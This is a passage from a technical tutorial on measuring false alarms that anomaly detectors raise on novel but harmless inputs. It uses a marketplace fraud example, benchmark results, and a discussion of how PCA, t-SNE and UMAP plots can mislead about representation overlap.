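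The false alarms on drone sellers are highly stable. Suppose the marketplace flags anyone who scores above the tenth-highest of its 999 references, and that it draws new references many times. If 1% of familiar sellers score at least as high as a given seller, the marketplace would flag that seller in about 46% of the draws. It would flag a drone seller who scores above every familiar seller in all of them. A rule based on stability would send the first seller to a human reviewer and freeze the harmless drone seller's account.

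Novelty rejection, in which a model abstains on unfamiliar inputs, targets the right inputs but is circular for a one-class detector. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that developers often use anomaly detectors to perform novelty rejection for other models. A one-class detector that abstained on everything unfamiliar would abstain on most of what it now flags.

A weakly supervised detector can also compare a seller with known frauds. Suppose the marketplace keeps all forty confirmed frauds as a second set of references and scores sellers by their distance from the centre of each group. The drone seller at (5, 6) is 7.8 units from the phone sellers' centre and 6.1 from the frauds' centre. If no reference is that far from its own group's centre, the p-value is 0.001 for the phone sellers and 1/41, or 0.024, for the frauds. The drone seller resembles neither group,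 so the marketplace can send the case to an investigator instead of freezing the account. A new type of fraud at (5, 6) would get the same p-values, so the marketplace would have to send it to an investigator too. OWAD similarly always asks people to label records whose outputs fall outside the range of the older sample.

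## How false alarms on novel benign inputs are measured

A marketplace that sends unfamiliar sellers to an investigator needs to know how many to expect. The detector's overall false positive rate is a poor guide because it averages over all harmless inputs. Novel inputs are usually a small minority of these, but they can cause most of the alarms.

### What a pooled result hides

Suppose a security team's detector scores a million events a day. A hundred of them are attacks, and the detector catches 90. Its false positive rate on familiar kinds of harmless events is 0.1%. If all the harmless events were familiar, the team would get about 1,090 alarms a day, and the precision, which is the share of alarms that are real attacks, would be 8.3%.

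Now suppose that 2% of the harmless events are novel and that the detector flags 60% of those:

| Group | Events | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Seen normals | 979,902 | 0.1% | 980 |
| Novel benign inputs | 19,998 | 60% | 11,999 |
| All events | 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 13,069 |

Alarms rise to about 13,070 and precision falls to 0.7%. If the team can investigate only 1,090 alarms and picks them at random, it will find seven or eight attacks instead of 90.

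The general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)[(1 − ν)f_s + νf_n])

where π is the share of events that are attacks, r the share of attacks caught, ν the share of harmless events that are novel, and f_s and f_n the false positive rates on seen normals and novel benign inputs. With the numbers above, precision halves when ν reaches just 0.18%, or about 1,800 events in a million.

Novel benign inputs barely change the AUROC when they are a small share of the normal test inputs, because the pooled AUROC weights each group by its share. If 2% of the normal inputs are novel, and the AUROC is 0.99 against seen normals and 0.50 against novel ones, the pooled AUROC is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.980.

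The AUROC of 0.50 also affects the order in which the team should check its alarms. Since 90% of attacks and 60% of novel events score above the threshold, the AUROC can be this low only if the novel events above the threshold usually outrank the attacks there. If one attack and one novel event are picked at random from above the threshold, the attack has the higher score at most 26% of the time. A team that works down from the highest score would therefore probably find fewer attacks than one that checks the same number of alarms at random.

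A useful test therefore reports results separately for seen normals, novel benign inputs and anomalies. It gives the share of each group that the detector flags at a single threshold, chosen without looking at the novel inputs. It also gives two AUROCs, one for anomalies against seen normals and one for anomalies against novel benign inputs. Readers can then put their own π and ν into the formula.

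The groups also have to be large enough. If the detector flags 12 of 20 novel inputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 39% to 78%. Testing a thousand drone sellers would give a much narrower interval, but it would apply only to drone sellers. Estimating the rate for novel inputs in general requires many kinds of them. The group of seen normals has to be large because their false positive rate is so low. A detector that flags none of 1,000 could still have a true rate of 0.3%.

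### Four ways to build a test

The difficult part is finding inputs that are known to be harmless and known to be missing from the training data. Researchers have four main ways of getting them:

| Design | At the marketplace | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a normal category | Train without phone sellers, then test on them | The false positive rate on a category that is certainly new | Whether real newcomers resemble the withheld category |
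| Split by time | Train on older accounts, test on later ones | How performance changes as real data age | Which of many simultaneous changes is responsible |
| Change the recording conditions | Darken the product photographs | The effect of one change while the content stays the same | How the detector treats new categories |
| Add labelled harmless look-alikes | Include clearance sales that resemble fraud | Which harmless activities trigger alarms | Look-alikes that nobody thought of |

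### Withholding a normal category

Pan and colleagues used this design to test TUNE, mostly with clusters of nodes in place of real categories. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) applied it to Windows programs. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, had learned from many labelled examples to separate malware from harmless software. On software built with familiar tools, its AUROC was 0.999993, and it caught 99.92% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

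Canale then withheld the harmless programs from one toolchain, the set of tools that turns source code into a finished program. MalConv's AUROC fell to 0.958, which many papers would present as a good result. But at every threshold that kept the false positive rate at or below 1%, MalConv caught no malware. It gave 18% of the withheld harmless files a score above 0.999.

A decision-tree model that used structural features of the files kept an AUROC of 0.9996 in the same test, so the withheld programs were not inherently hard to distinguish from malware. MalConv had probably learned, at least in part, to recognise the tools used to build the harmless software.

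Leaving out one toolchain tests only one category, and another might have produced more false alarms or none. A fuller test would leave out each category in turn, retrain the detector each time and report the full range of false positive rates. It also needs a control, which is the false positive rate on the same category when training includes it. A detector may flag some phone sellers even after training on thousands of them, and novelty doesn't cause those alarms.

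The category must also be absent from the training data. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) found familiar objects among the supposedly new classes of several image benchmarks. One benchmark counted "pastry dough" as new although the training data had a class called "dough". To avoid this in their own benchmark, Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another six reviewing the images. Familiar objects in a test of false alarms make a detector look better than it is. If a quarter of the "novel" inputs were actually familiar and raised no false alarms, a false positive rate of 60% on the truly novel inputs would be measured as 45%.

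### Splitting by time

*AnoShift*, the 2022 benchmark built on the Kyoto network traffic, uses 2006–2010 for training. It then tests detectors on other records from those years, on 2011–2013 and on 2014–2015. These are the AUROCs of four of its eleven detectors:

| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.350 |
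| Autoencoder | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |
| COPOD, which scores how extreme each feature is | 0.856 | 0.542 | 0.504 |

COPOD was the best of the eleven detectors in the last period, but it did no better than chance. The other three detectors in the table usually gave harmless traffic a higher score than attacks.

False alarms on new kinds of harmless traffic explain only part of these figures. *AnoShift* also measured distances between the groups and found that harmless traffic from 2014–2015 was far from the harmless traffic used in training, while attacks from those years had become quite similar to that training traffic. One likely cause is that the share of DNS traffic (the lookups that turn website names into addresses) jumped from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Either change, in the harmless traffic or in the attacks, lowers AUROC, so a drop in AUROC doesn't show which one caused it. A threshold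 fixed on the 2006–2010 data would have distinguished them, because false alarms on later harmless traffic and missed attacks would be counted separately.

A time split also doesn't show which later records are novel. Most harmless traffic in 2011 may have been of kinds already common in 2010. To get a false positive rate for novel inputs, someone has to sort the later records, for example by whether their type of service ever appeared in training.

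Precision on this dataset would be a poor guide to precision elsewhere, because the traffic comes from decoy machines and 89.5% of the records are attacks. A detector that raised alarms at random would have a precision of 89.5% here, but 0.01% in the million-event example. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, has the same problem. Flagging every record in the full Kyoto dataset gives an F1 of 0.94. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) reports F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's on three sets of network traffic, one of them from Kyoto. A gain in F1 can come from catching more attacks, so it doesn't show that false alarms fell.

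### Changing the recording conditions

If a test alters only the recording conditions, any change in an image's score comes from them. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) used four image collections to build a benchmark of this type, known as ADShift. Every detector trains on normal images from one condition only. RD4AD, the strongest of the existing detectors on most of the unshifted data, trains one network to reproduce the features that another computes, and treats a poor match as a sign of an anomaly. Its AUROCs were:

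| Images | Training conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.989 | Coloured patches behind the digits: 0.581 |
| Photographs of seven kinds of subject | 0.815 | Art 0.611, cartoons 0.603, sketches 0.551 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.846 | Brightness 0.759, contrast 0.653, blur 0.667, noise 0.588 |
| Manufactured goods (MVTec) | 0.986 | Brightness 0.965, contrast 0.941, blur 0.989, noise 0.901 |

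RD4AD lost little on images of manufactured goods, and blur helped slightly, but these images were changed less than the small photographs. When the benchmark altered the contrast of the manufactured-goods images more strongly, RD4AD and two of its variants lost about 30 to 35 points. The result of such a test depends heavily on how strong a change the experimenter picks.

Simulated changes may differ from real ones. *Env-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) instead used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife camera photographs, each labeled with the environment it came from.

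ImageNet-OOD makes a harder comparison, because it puts familiar objects in a new style directly against the new objects that a detector is supposed to find. It has 31,807 images from 637 classes that are missing from ImageNet-1K, a standard training set with 1,000 classes. Yang and colleagues applied nine detectors to 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average probability that a new object gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one:

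| Detector | Familiar objects in ordinary photographs | Familiar objects in artistic renditions | Familiar objects in sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

All nine detectors had an AUROC below 0.5 on both artistic renditions and sketches. They usually gave a sketch of a familiar object a higher anomaly score than a photograph of something entirely new. Pooling the results would have hidden this, because if sketches made up 2% of the familiar images and ordinary photographs the rest, ViM's AUROC would fall only from 0.798 to 0.788.

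Part of the effect could come from sketches being less like the training photographs than the new objects are. Yang and colleagues checked this with the artistic renditions by using a separate network to measure each image's distance from the nearest training image, then comparing groups at similar distances. Energy, ViM and a third detector, ReAct, still reacted more to the new style than to the new classes. Even a zoom can have a large effect. ViM ranked one photograph of an ostrich as more familiar than over 99% of the new-class images before the zoom and 61.6% after it, although the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence.

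Yang and colleagues also ran seven of the detectors on untrained networks with random weights. These networks had seen no images, so AUROC should be about 0.5, and on the new classes it was. But the detectors still scored blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Some of the reaction to recording conditions therefore comes from the network's structure and the scoring formula, not from the training data. This control takes little compute, and anyone who tests a neural detector on altered images could run it.

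Whether an alarm on a sketch is false depends on what the user wants the detector to flag. Many people use these detectors to catch a classifier's mistakes, and classifiers make many on sketches. When Yang and colleagues counted every misclassified image as one to flag, the AUROC of the largest class probability in the comparison with sketches rose from 0.464 to 0.768, even though the scores were the same. A test has to state which inputs count as harmless for its false positive rate to be interpretable.

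### Adding labelled look-alikes

Canale's main experiments simulate a large technology company whose systems log about 415,000 events a day. The simulation includes 26 types of attack as well as harmless activities that resemble them, such as emergency repairs, product launches, nightly backups and new software. Canale also labels the harmless activities, so every false alarm has a known cause.

Labels for harmless activity that resembles an attack are most useful if they also record whether the activity is novel. A nightly backup may look like data theft, but a detector trained on backups should have learned to accept them, so an alarm on one indicates a poor model of familiar data. An alarm on new software is due to its novelty, because nothing in the training data matches it.

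Canale measures detectors by recall within a budget, which is the share of attacks they find before raising more than ten false alarms a day. For three of them, the figures were:

| Detector | False alarms a day at its usual threshold | Attacks found at that threshold | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour baselines, which flag combinations never seen before and unusual volumes | 317 | 56% | 7% |
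| Isolation Forest, which scores each hour's activity | 270 | 36% | 3% |
| Fixed signatures of known attacks | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |

The behaviour baselines raise fewer than one false alarm per thousand events, a low rate that still produces far too many alarms for a team that can read only ten a day. Counting false alarms per day shows this problem more clearly than a rate per event.

Canale points out that the simulated people in the default version of the data behave much more alike than real people do. Real staff with odd habits would probably cause more false alarms than the simulation suggests.

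### A misplaced threshold or a failed ranking

A detector can have a high false positive rate on novel inputs because its threshold is misplaced or because its scores don't separate harmless inputs from anomalies. Suppose a factory's detector gives sound parts scores of 1 and 2 and defective parts 5 and 6, with the threshold at 4. In dim light, every score rises by 10. The detector now flags all the sound parts, but it still ranks them (11 and 12) below the defective ones (15 and 16), so raising the threshold to 14 in dim light would fix the problem. If dim light instead gave the sound parts 11 and 15 and the defective parts 12 and 14, no threshold could separate them.

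Tests that compute AUROC separately for each condition, as ADShift does, can't detect a misplaced threshold. In the first case, the AUROC is a perfect 1 in both bright and dim light, but it is 0.75 over all the parts if half come from each.

*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, from October 2026, uses this difference to measure both causes. Its test images show five kinds of product, some with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. Software leaves each image unaltered, darkens it by 20, 40 or 60%, or shrinks the picture by 5, 10 or 15%, choosing among the seven options at random. The study computes AUROC on unaltered images, then the average AUROC within the six altered conditions, then a single AUROC over the random mixture. The first drop measures failed ranking, and the second measures scores that have moved between conditions:

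| Detector | Unaltered | Within altered conditions | Mixture | Lost to failed ranking | Lost to shifted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 85.6 | 62.3 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

In total, the four detectors lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points. CSAD and SALAD perform almost equally well on unaltered images and lose almost the same amount on the mixture, but for different reasons. Separate thresholds for each lighting level and camera position would recover much of SALAD's loss but little of CSAD's, because CSAD can no longer reliably rank a defective product above a sound one even when both photographs are equally dark. SALAD's true ranking loss may be larger than measured, because the study had to take one of SALAD's inputs from the unaltered images.

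How much AUROC falls when scores shift between conditions depends on the test's mix of conditions as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector ranks perfectly within every condition, but its scores for different conditions never overlap. Its AUROC is 0.57 with seven equally common conditions and 0.75 with two. If only 2% of the images come from a single new condition, its AUROC is 0.98, even if it flags every defect-free product in those images. The changes here were also synthetic, whereas real low light adds noise and uneven shadows.

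To separate the two causes, a test needs both anomalies and harmless inputs from the new group. If the marketplace tests only honest drone sellers, it can learn that it flags 60% of them, but not whether a higher threshold for drone sellers would still catch the fraudulent ones.

### When two tests use different data

*RankShift*, from August 2026, compares the mix of message types in a time window with that of a harmless reference period. It reports an AUROC of 0.983 on the Thunderbird logs and a 21.3% detection rate at the 5% alert level, but no single ranking could produce both figures. The paper explains the gap by noting that AUROC covers all thresholds and the detection rate covers only one, but the two figures also come from different tests.

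For the AUROC, the reference came from the first half of the logs and the test windows from the second half. For the alerts, the reference, the windows used to set the threshold and the harmless test windows all came from the second half. Results on the BGL logs, from another supercomputer, show how much this can matter:

| Logs | AUROC, reference from the first half | Anomalies caught at the 5% level, reference from the second half | Observed false positive rate |
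|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 0.699 | 76.0% | 3.8% |
| Thunderbird | 0.983 | 21.3% | 4.6% |

The dataset with the worse AUROC has the better detection rate. On BGL, too, the two figures can't come from the same ranking, since catching 76.0% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 3.8% implies an AUROC of at least 0.73. A plausible reason is that harmless messages on BGL had changed by the second half, so an old reference made ordinary windows look abnormal. It is less clear why the old reference did so well on Thunderbird.

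The false positive rates of 3.8% and 4.6% therefore apply to a detector with an up-to-date reference, for which few harmless windows are novel. The test with the outdated reference probably contained more novel windows, but *RankShift* reports only an AUROC for it. Neither test gives the false positive rate that a user would see after running the detector for a while without updating its reference.

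Each alert also covers a window of time rather than a single message, and the windows differ in length. Thunderbird's windows are one minute long, so 4.6% means about 66 false alarms a day. BGL's are one hour long, so 3.8% means about one a day.

### A benign shift that raised few alarms

Unfamiliar data don't always cause many false alarms. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) presents a test for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. The test compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones by how widely their representations are spread and how those representations react to added noise.

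Zhou and colleagues used CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs of the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10, as a harmless shift. With batches of 50 images, the spread measure flagged 9.75% of the harmless batches and the noise measure 7.77%. Both flagged every batch of attacked images. The paper uses a 5% significance level for similar tests, so the shift raised the false alarm rate slightly. Both measures still ranked attacked batches above harmless ones almost every time, with AUROCs of 1.0000 and 0.9996. When they raised the thresholds until only 1% of the harmless batches were flagged, the two measures still caught 99.93% and 99.57% of the attacked batches.

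This is good evidence that a detector can tolerate some harmless change if its score responds to something specific to attacks. But the shift was mild, with no new kinds of object, and it was the only harmless shift in the experiment.

The percentages also refer to batches, and a batch test can miss a single unfamiliar input. In another of their experiments, the combined test flagged 65% of batches when five of the 50 images were adversarial, but only 5% when one was, which is no more than its false-alarm rate. One drone seller among 49 phone sellers would probably also go unnoticed, whatever score that seller would get alone.

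A false-alarm rate per batch is not directly comparable with a rate per input. A detector that flags 1% of clean images independently would raise at least one alarm in 39% of clean batches of 50. Measured per batch, it looks far worse than a batch test that flags 10% of clean batches, even though it flags only 1 in 100 clean images.

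## How to plot representations and read the overlap

A detector that flags 60% of drone sellers may do so because its network gives them nearly the same representations as frauds, which is called *representation overlap*. Or the network may separate the two groups, but both still get high anomaly scores. Researchers often check for overlap by plotting the representations as points on a two-dimensional map. Reducing hundreds of numbers to two loses information, so the map can show overlap that doesn't exist in the model or fail to show overlap that does.

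### Preparing the plot

The procedure is much the same for most detectors:

1. Choose the layer whose output the score uses directly.
2. Run the detector on anomalies, novel benign inputs and seen normals left out of training. Save each input's representation, its score and whether it triggered an alarm.
3. Pick equal numbers from the three groups at random.
4. Centre and scale all the vectors using the averages and spreads of the seen normals.
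5. Fit a single map to all the vectors, from before and after the shift, and draw the panels on the same axes.
6. Beside the map, draw a histogram of the scores for each group and mark the threshold.

For Deep SVDD, the layer to plot is the network's output, φ(x). For DevNet, it is the input to the final linear unit. Plotting an autoencoder's narrow middle layer can mislead, because that layer holds only what the network can reproduce. The two-feature autoencoder from earlier gives the honest drone seller at (2, 6) and a phone seller at (4, 4) the same middle-layer value, so they appear at the same spot even though their scores are 8 and 0. Plotting the differences between input and copy, x − x̂, would separate them.

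If the marketplace has only forty frauds, it can plot forty sellers from each group and repeat the plot with other random selections. The histograms can include every seller, as long as each group's bars add up to 100%.

Scaling each group separately would remove the shift that the plot should show. If drone sellers' return rates average 5 and phone sellers' average 0, subtracting each group's own average makes both averages 0.

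Plotting the same points before and after the shift shows which ones moved. For a change in lighting, each pair of points, joined by a line, can represent photographs of the same product in bright and dim light. Drone sellers have no points from before the shift, so the first panel leaves them out.

Comparing a detector with an updated version of itself is harder, because the two networks may use different coordinates. If an update reversed the sign of every entry in the representation and of the centre c, all Deep SVDD scores would stay the same, but every point would move to the opposite side of the map. Comparing the two versions' scores and alarms is safer than comparing their maps.

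### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most. It projects every vector onto the plane through these two directions. No other projection onto a plane keeps more of the total variance.

Group sizes affect which plane PCA picks. Suppose phone and drone sellers both have a variance of 1 in each of two features and differ by 10 units in a third. With 10,000 phone sellers and 20 drone sellers, the third feature has a variance of 0.2, so PCA drops it and the groups overlap in the plot. With equal numbers, the variance is 25, and the third feature becomes the plot's main axis.

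*t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding* (t-SNE) instead tries to keep near neighbours together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the method. It first converts the distances from each representation zᵢ into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖zⱼ − zᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖zₖ − zᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²), with k ≠ i

The two directions are then combined into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points. On the map, where the points have positions yᵢ, the matching probability qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). The software moves the points to minimise the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

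KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Each term is weighted by pᵢⱼ, so separating two close neighbours increases the sum considerably. For example, a pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 adds 0.23. Placing two distant points close together, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, subtracts 0.023 and is penalised only indirectly, because it leaves less probability for other pairs. Large distances on the map are therefore much less reliable than close neighbourhoods.

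The user sets the *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. The software chooses each width σᵢ so that 2^H equals the perplexity, where H is the entropy of p(·|i) in bits. Thirty equally likely neighbours give a perplexity of 30, while three neighbours with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give about 2.8. Van der Maaten and Hinton, who introduced t-SNE in 2008, suggested values between 5 and 50.

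UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also focuses on neighbours. It links each point to its nearest ones, 15 by default, then pulls linked points together on the map and pushes others apart. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends starting t-SNE from a PCA map, using a high learning rate and combining similarities at several scales to make the broad layout more faithful.

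### Overlap, gaps and sizes

Groups that overlap on a map may still be easy to separate in the full space. Suppose a representation has three entries. The first two vary in the same way for honest drone sellers and frauds, with a variance of 9 each. The third is 0 for every honest seller and 1 for every fraud. If the groups are the same size, the third entry has a variance of only 0.25, so a two-dimensional PCA map includes only the first two. The map keeps 98.6% of the total variance but shows complete overlap, because it drops the one entry that separates the groups perfectly.

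Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found this kind of error in real data. They compared gene activity in cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus. With one way of scaling the data, cells from the two conditions were completely unmixed within some populations in the full space, but a UMAP plot showed them well mixed. With another, the cells were well mixed in the full space and less mixed on the plot.

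A gap doesn't show how far apart two groups are, either. Bergam and colleagues use the fact that adding the same number C to every squared distance leaves a t-SNE map unchanged. Adding C multiplies the top and bottom of p(j|i) by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose the members of two groups are 1 unit from one another and 3 units from members of the other group. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes these distances 31.64 and 31.76. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can draw the same map. Adding C also keeps the distances in the same order, so the gap on this map correctly shows that members of a group are closer to one another than to outsiders, but not by how much.

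Cluster sizes can also mislead, because t-SNE gives each point its own width σᵢ. If one group is ten times as spread out as another, widths ten times as large give it the same neighbour probabilities. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots two such groups, which come out about the same size. A compact cluster of drone sellers on a t-SNE map is therefore no evidence that they closely resemble one another.

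They also tested whether the plots preserve distances between groups, using three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the difference, but lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the difference. Random data can also appear to have groups. When they drew 500 points from a single bell-shaped distribution in 100 dimensions, a perplexity of 2 produced dramatic clumps.

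These maps can hide extreme anomalies. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't draw one point far away from all the others, whatever the input. A point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however remote it is, so t-SNE has to place it near other points. In their experiments, distant outliers often landed inside clusters of ordinary points. A fraud with a very high Deep SVDD score could appear among the phone sellers.

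### Adding points and repeating runs

Refitting a t-SNE or UMAP map after adding points can move all the old ones. For example, Bergam and colleagues drew points from two high-dimensional clusters, which t-SNE separated. When they added one point at the average of the whole dataset, the two clusters disappeared from the map. In many dimensions, the original points can all be nearly the same distance from one another but closer to the average, so the added point becomes a near neighbour of all of them.

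If a marketplace draws one map before the drone sellers arrive and another afterwards, the phone sellers may appear to move because the map was refitted. The same caution applies to Pan and colleagues' before-and-after plots for TUNE, although the rise they measured in familiar nodes' scores doesn't depend on a map. Fitting one map to all the vectors avoids part of the problem, because both panels then share a layout.

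Projecting new points onto an old map can also mislead. Chari and Pachter projected uniformly random points onto a UMAP map fitted to cells, and the points took on a structure similar to the cells'. PCA applies a fixed formula to new points, but it can hide what is new about them. If drone sellers differ from phone sellers only in a feature that never varied in the old data, a PCA plane fitted to that data ignores the feature, and the drone sellers land among the phone sellers.

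Repeated runs with identical settings can also produce different maps. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, made up to 1,000 UMAP maps of each of 31 datasets. For one dataset, the apparent number of clusters changed from run to run. They suggest aligning the maps and plotting each point's median position, so that nobody has to choose a single run.

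But agreement between runs doesn't prove that a pattern is real. For points drawn from a three-dimensional bell-shaped cloud, the median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to a single map, and both showed dense and sparse patches that were not in the distribution. Adding 1% or 5% noise to the input before each run reduced these false patterns and barely changed the maps' average quality. More noise preserved the broad layout better but damaged local neighbourhoods. For the marketplace, a reasonable check is to redraw the map with several perplexities, random seeds and small amounts of noise, and to distrust any overlap or gap that appears in only some of the maps.

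### Decision boundaries and histograms

A curve drawn on the map between normal and anomalous points is not the detector's decision boundary. In the three-entry example, suppose the detector flags everything whose third entry exceeds 0.5. The PCA map shows only the first two entries, so the detector flags some sellers and accepts others at any given spot, and no curve on that map can reproduce its decisions. On a t-SNE map, most empty positions don't correspond to any particular representation, so software that fills in the background can only estimate the detector's decisions there. Colouring the points by the detector's actual decisions avoids both problems.

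Score histograms show whether the overlap on the map affects the alarms. The score is a single number, so plotting it requires no projection. If drone sellers and frauds mix on the map but their scores barely overlap, the map has probably lost the difference that the score is based on. If they form separate groups on the map but both score above the threshold, the representation may contain a difference that the score doesn't reflect. Either pattern is a reason to test whether the two groups are separate in the full space.

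Han and colleagues drew such histograms for each period in their data. On logs from one power-grid device, the outputs changed suddenly after a system update altered the order in which services ran. On a set of computer logins, the outputs changed mostly in the middle of their range, which had little effect on detection because alarms depend mainly on extreme outputs. This second change could have gone unnoticed if they had only counted false alarms.

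### The dispute over these maps

Chari and Pachter argue that two-dimensional maps are counterproductive for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full space with its 30 nearest on the map. The average dissimilarity was above 0.7, which corresponds to sharing fewer than 14 of the 30. They also trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures, which compare distances within and between cell types, the elephant was about as faithful to the data as the t-SNE and UMAP maps.

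Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that those measures cover only distances. They instead checked whether a cell's neighbours on the map had the same type as the cell. t-SNE and UMAP scored above 90% on all three datasets, while PCA and the elephant stayed below 62%. But every method recovered fewer than 40% of the ten nearest neighbours. Most of the type labels came from earlier clustering, which might favour maps that show clusters, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

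The reply is convincing for large, distinct groups such as common cell types, but less so for a few frauds among many honest sellers. If 1% of the plotted sellers are frauds and each is surrounded by honest sellers, classifying sellers by their neighbours misses every fraud yet is still 99% accurate.

Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use them for quantitative analysis. Lause and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the full space. For example, a map can suggest that drone sellers overlap with frauds, but the evidence has to come from the original vectors and the scores.

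### A close look at OWAD's plot

Han and colleagues plotted how OWAD's update changed DeepLog's decisions on logs from the BlueGene/L supercomputer. They selected some sequences from the test data for the first period after training. They then used PCA to reduce the recurrent network's hidden states, which summarise the lines it has read, to two dimensions. Both panels show the same sequences, with the detector before the update on the left and after it on the right. The background shading represents DeepLog's confidence that a sequence is normal, and points in the white region count as anomalies.

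Before the update, the selected points include seven false positives and five false negatives. Afterwards, there are no false positives and two false negatives. Han and colleagues also give totals for the full test set, which show a smaller improvement:

| Errors | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, selected points | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| False positives, full test | 2,404 | 1,491 | 38% |
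| False negatives, selected points | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| False negatives, full test | 135 | 120 | 11% |

If the update removed 38% of the old false positives and created no new ones, the chance that seven picked at random would all disappear is about 1 in 900. The totals can't show whether the update removed more than 38% and also created some new ones. Han and colleagues describe the points as representative, but the plot makes the update look more effective than it was on the full test.

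The background needs as much caution as the points. Han and colleagues couldn't observe the model's true normal region, so they simulated the background from samples and outputs across all the periods. DeepLog's alarm also depends on the next line, which isn't included in the hidden state used to predict it. Two sequences with the same hidden state can therefore get different decisions, so no boundary between hidden states, even before PCA, could match the detector exactly.

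The update also changes the network's weights, and therefore its hidden states. If both panels use the old hidden states, the right panel doesn't show the updated model's representations. If each panel uses the hidden states of its own model, the same position may mean something different in each.

A plot of selected points can show that something happens at least once, but not how often, because the proportion in the plot depends on who chose the points and how. One harmless sequence that the detector flags before the update and accepts afterwards is enough to show that an update can correct such an error. To estimate how often it does, Han and colleagues could have picked 100 of the 2,404 false positives at random before running the update. If the update had corrected 38 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share corrected would have been about 29% to 48%.

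## How to measure the overlap and locate its cause

When drone sellers appear to overlap with frauds on a map, the marketplace still has to measure the overlap and find which part of its detector loses the information that distinguishes the two groups. If it has some confirmed frauds and some drone sellers it knows to be honest, it can do both using their raw features, representations and scores.

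### Four measures in the full space

The *neighbour share* is the proportion of anomalies among a newcomer's nearest neighbours. For each drone seller, the marketplace finds the k closest representations among the frauds and the other drone sellers, and computes

share = (number of frauds among the k neighbours) / k

It then averages the result over all drone sellers. With 40 frauds and 40 drone sellers, the average is 0 if the groups lie far apart and about 0.51 if they mix completely, since 40 of the other 79 sellers are frauds. With 40 frauds and 1,000 drone sellers, complete mixing gives only 0.04, so the groups should be the same size. The individual shares also identify the drone sellers that are surrounded by frauds.

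A high neighbour share doesn't prove that the groups are inseparable. Ho (2003), in *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*, notes that even when a straight line separates two groups, most points can lie next to the boundary if the gap is narrower than the distances within each group. Suppose frauds and drone sellers differ by exactly 1 in one entry of the representation, while 50 other entries vary independently with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two sellers in the same group averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the average for two sellers in different groups is 101. The neighbour share is then a little under half, although one entry separates the groups perfectly.

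Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found something similar with real images in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*. They trained a network to sort pictures by style and then showed it quick sketches, a style it had not seen. Nine scoring methods detected the sketches with average AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.97. A nearest-neighbour score averaged 0.54 and varied widely between training runs, probably because the sketches lay close to some of the familiar pictures.

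The *Fisher ratio* compares the gap between two averages with the spread around them. For one entry of the representation, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², it is

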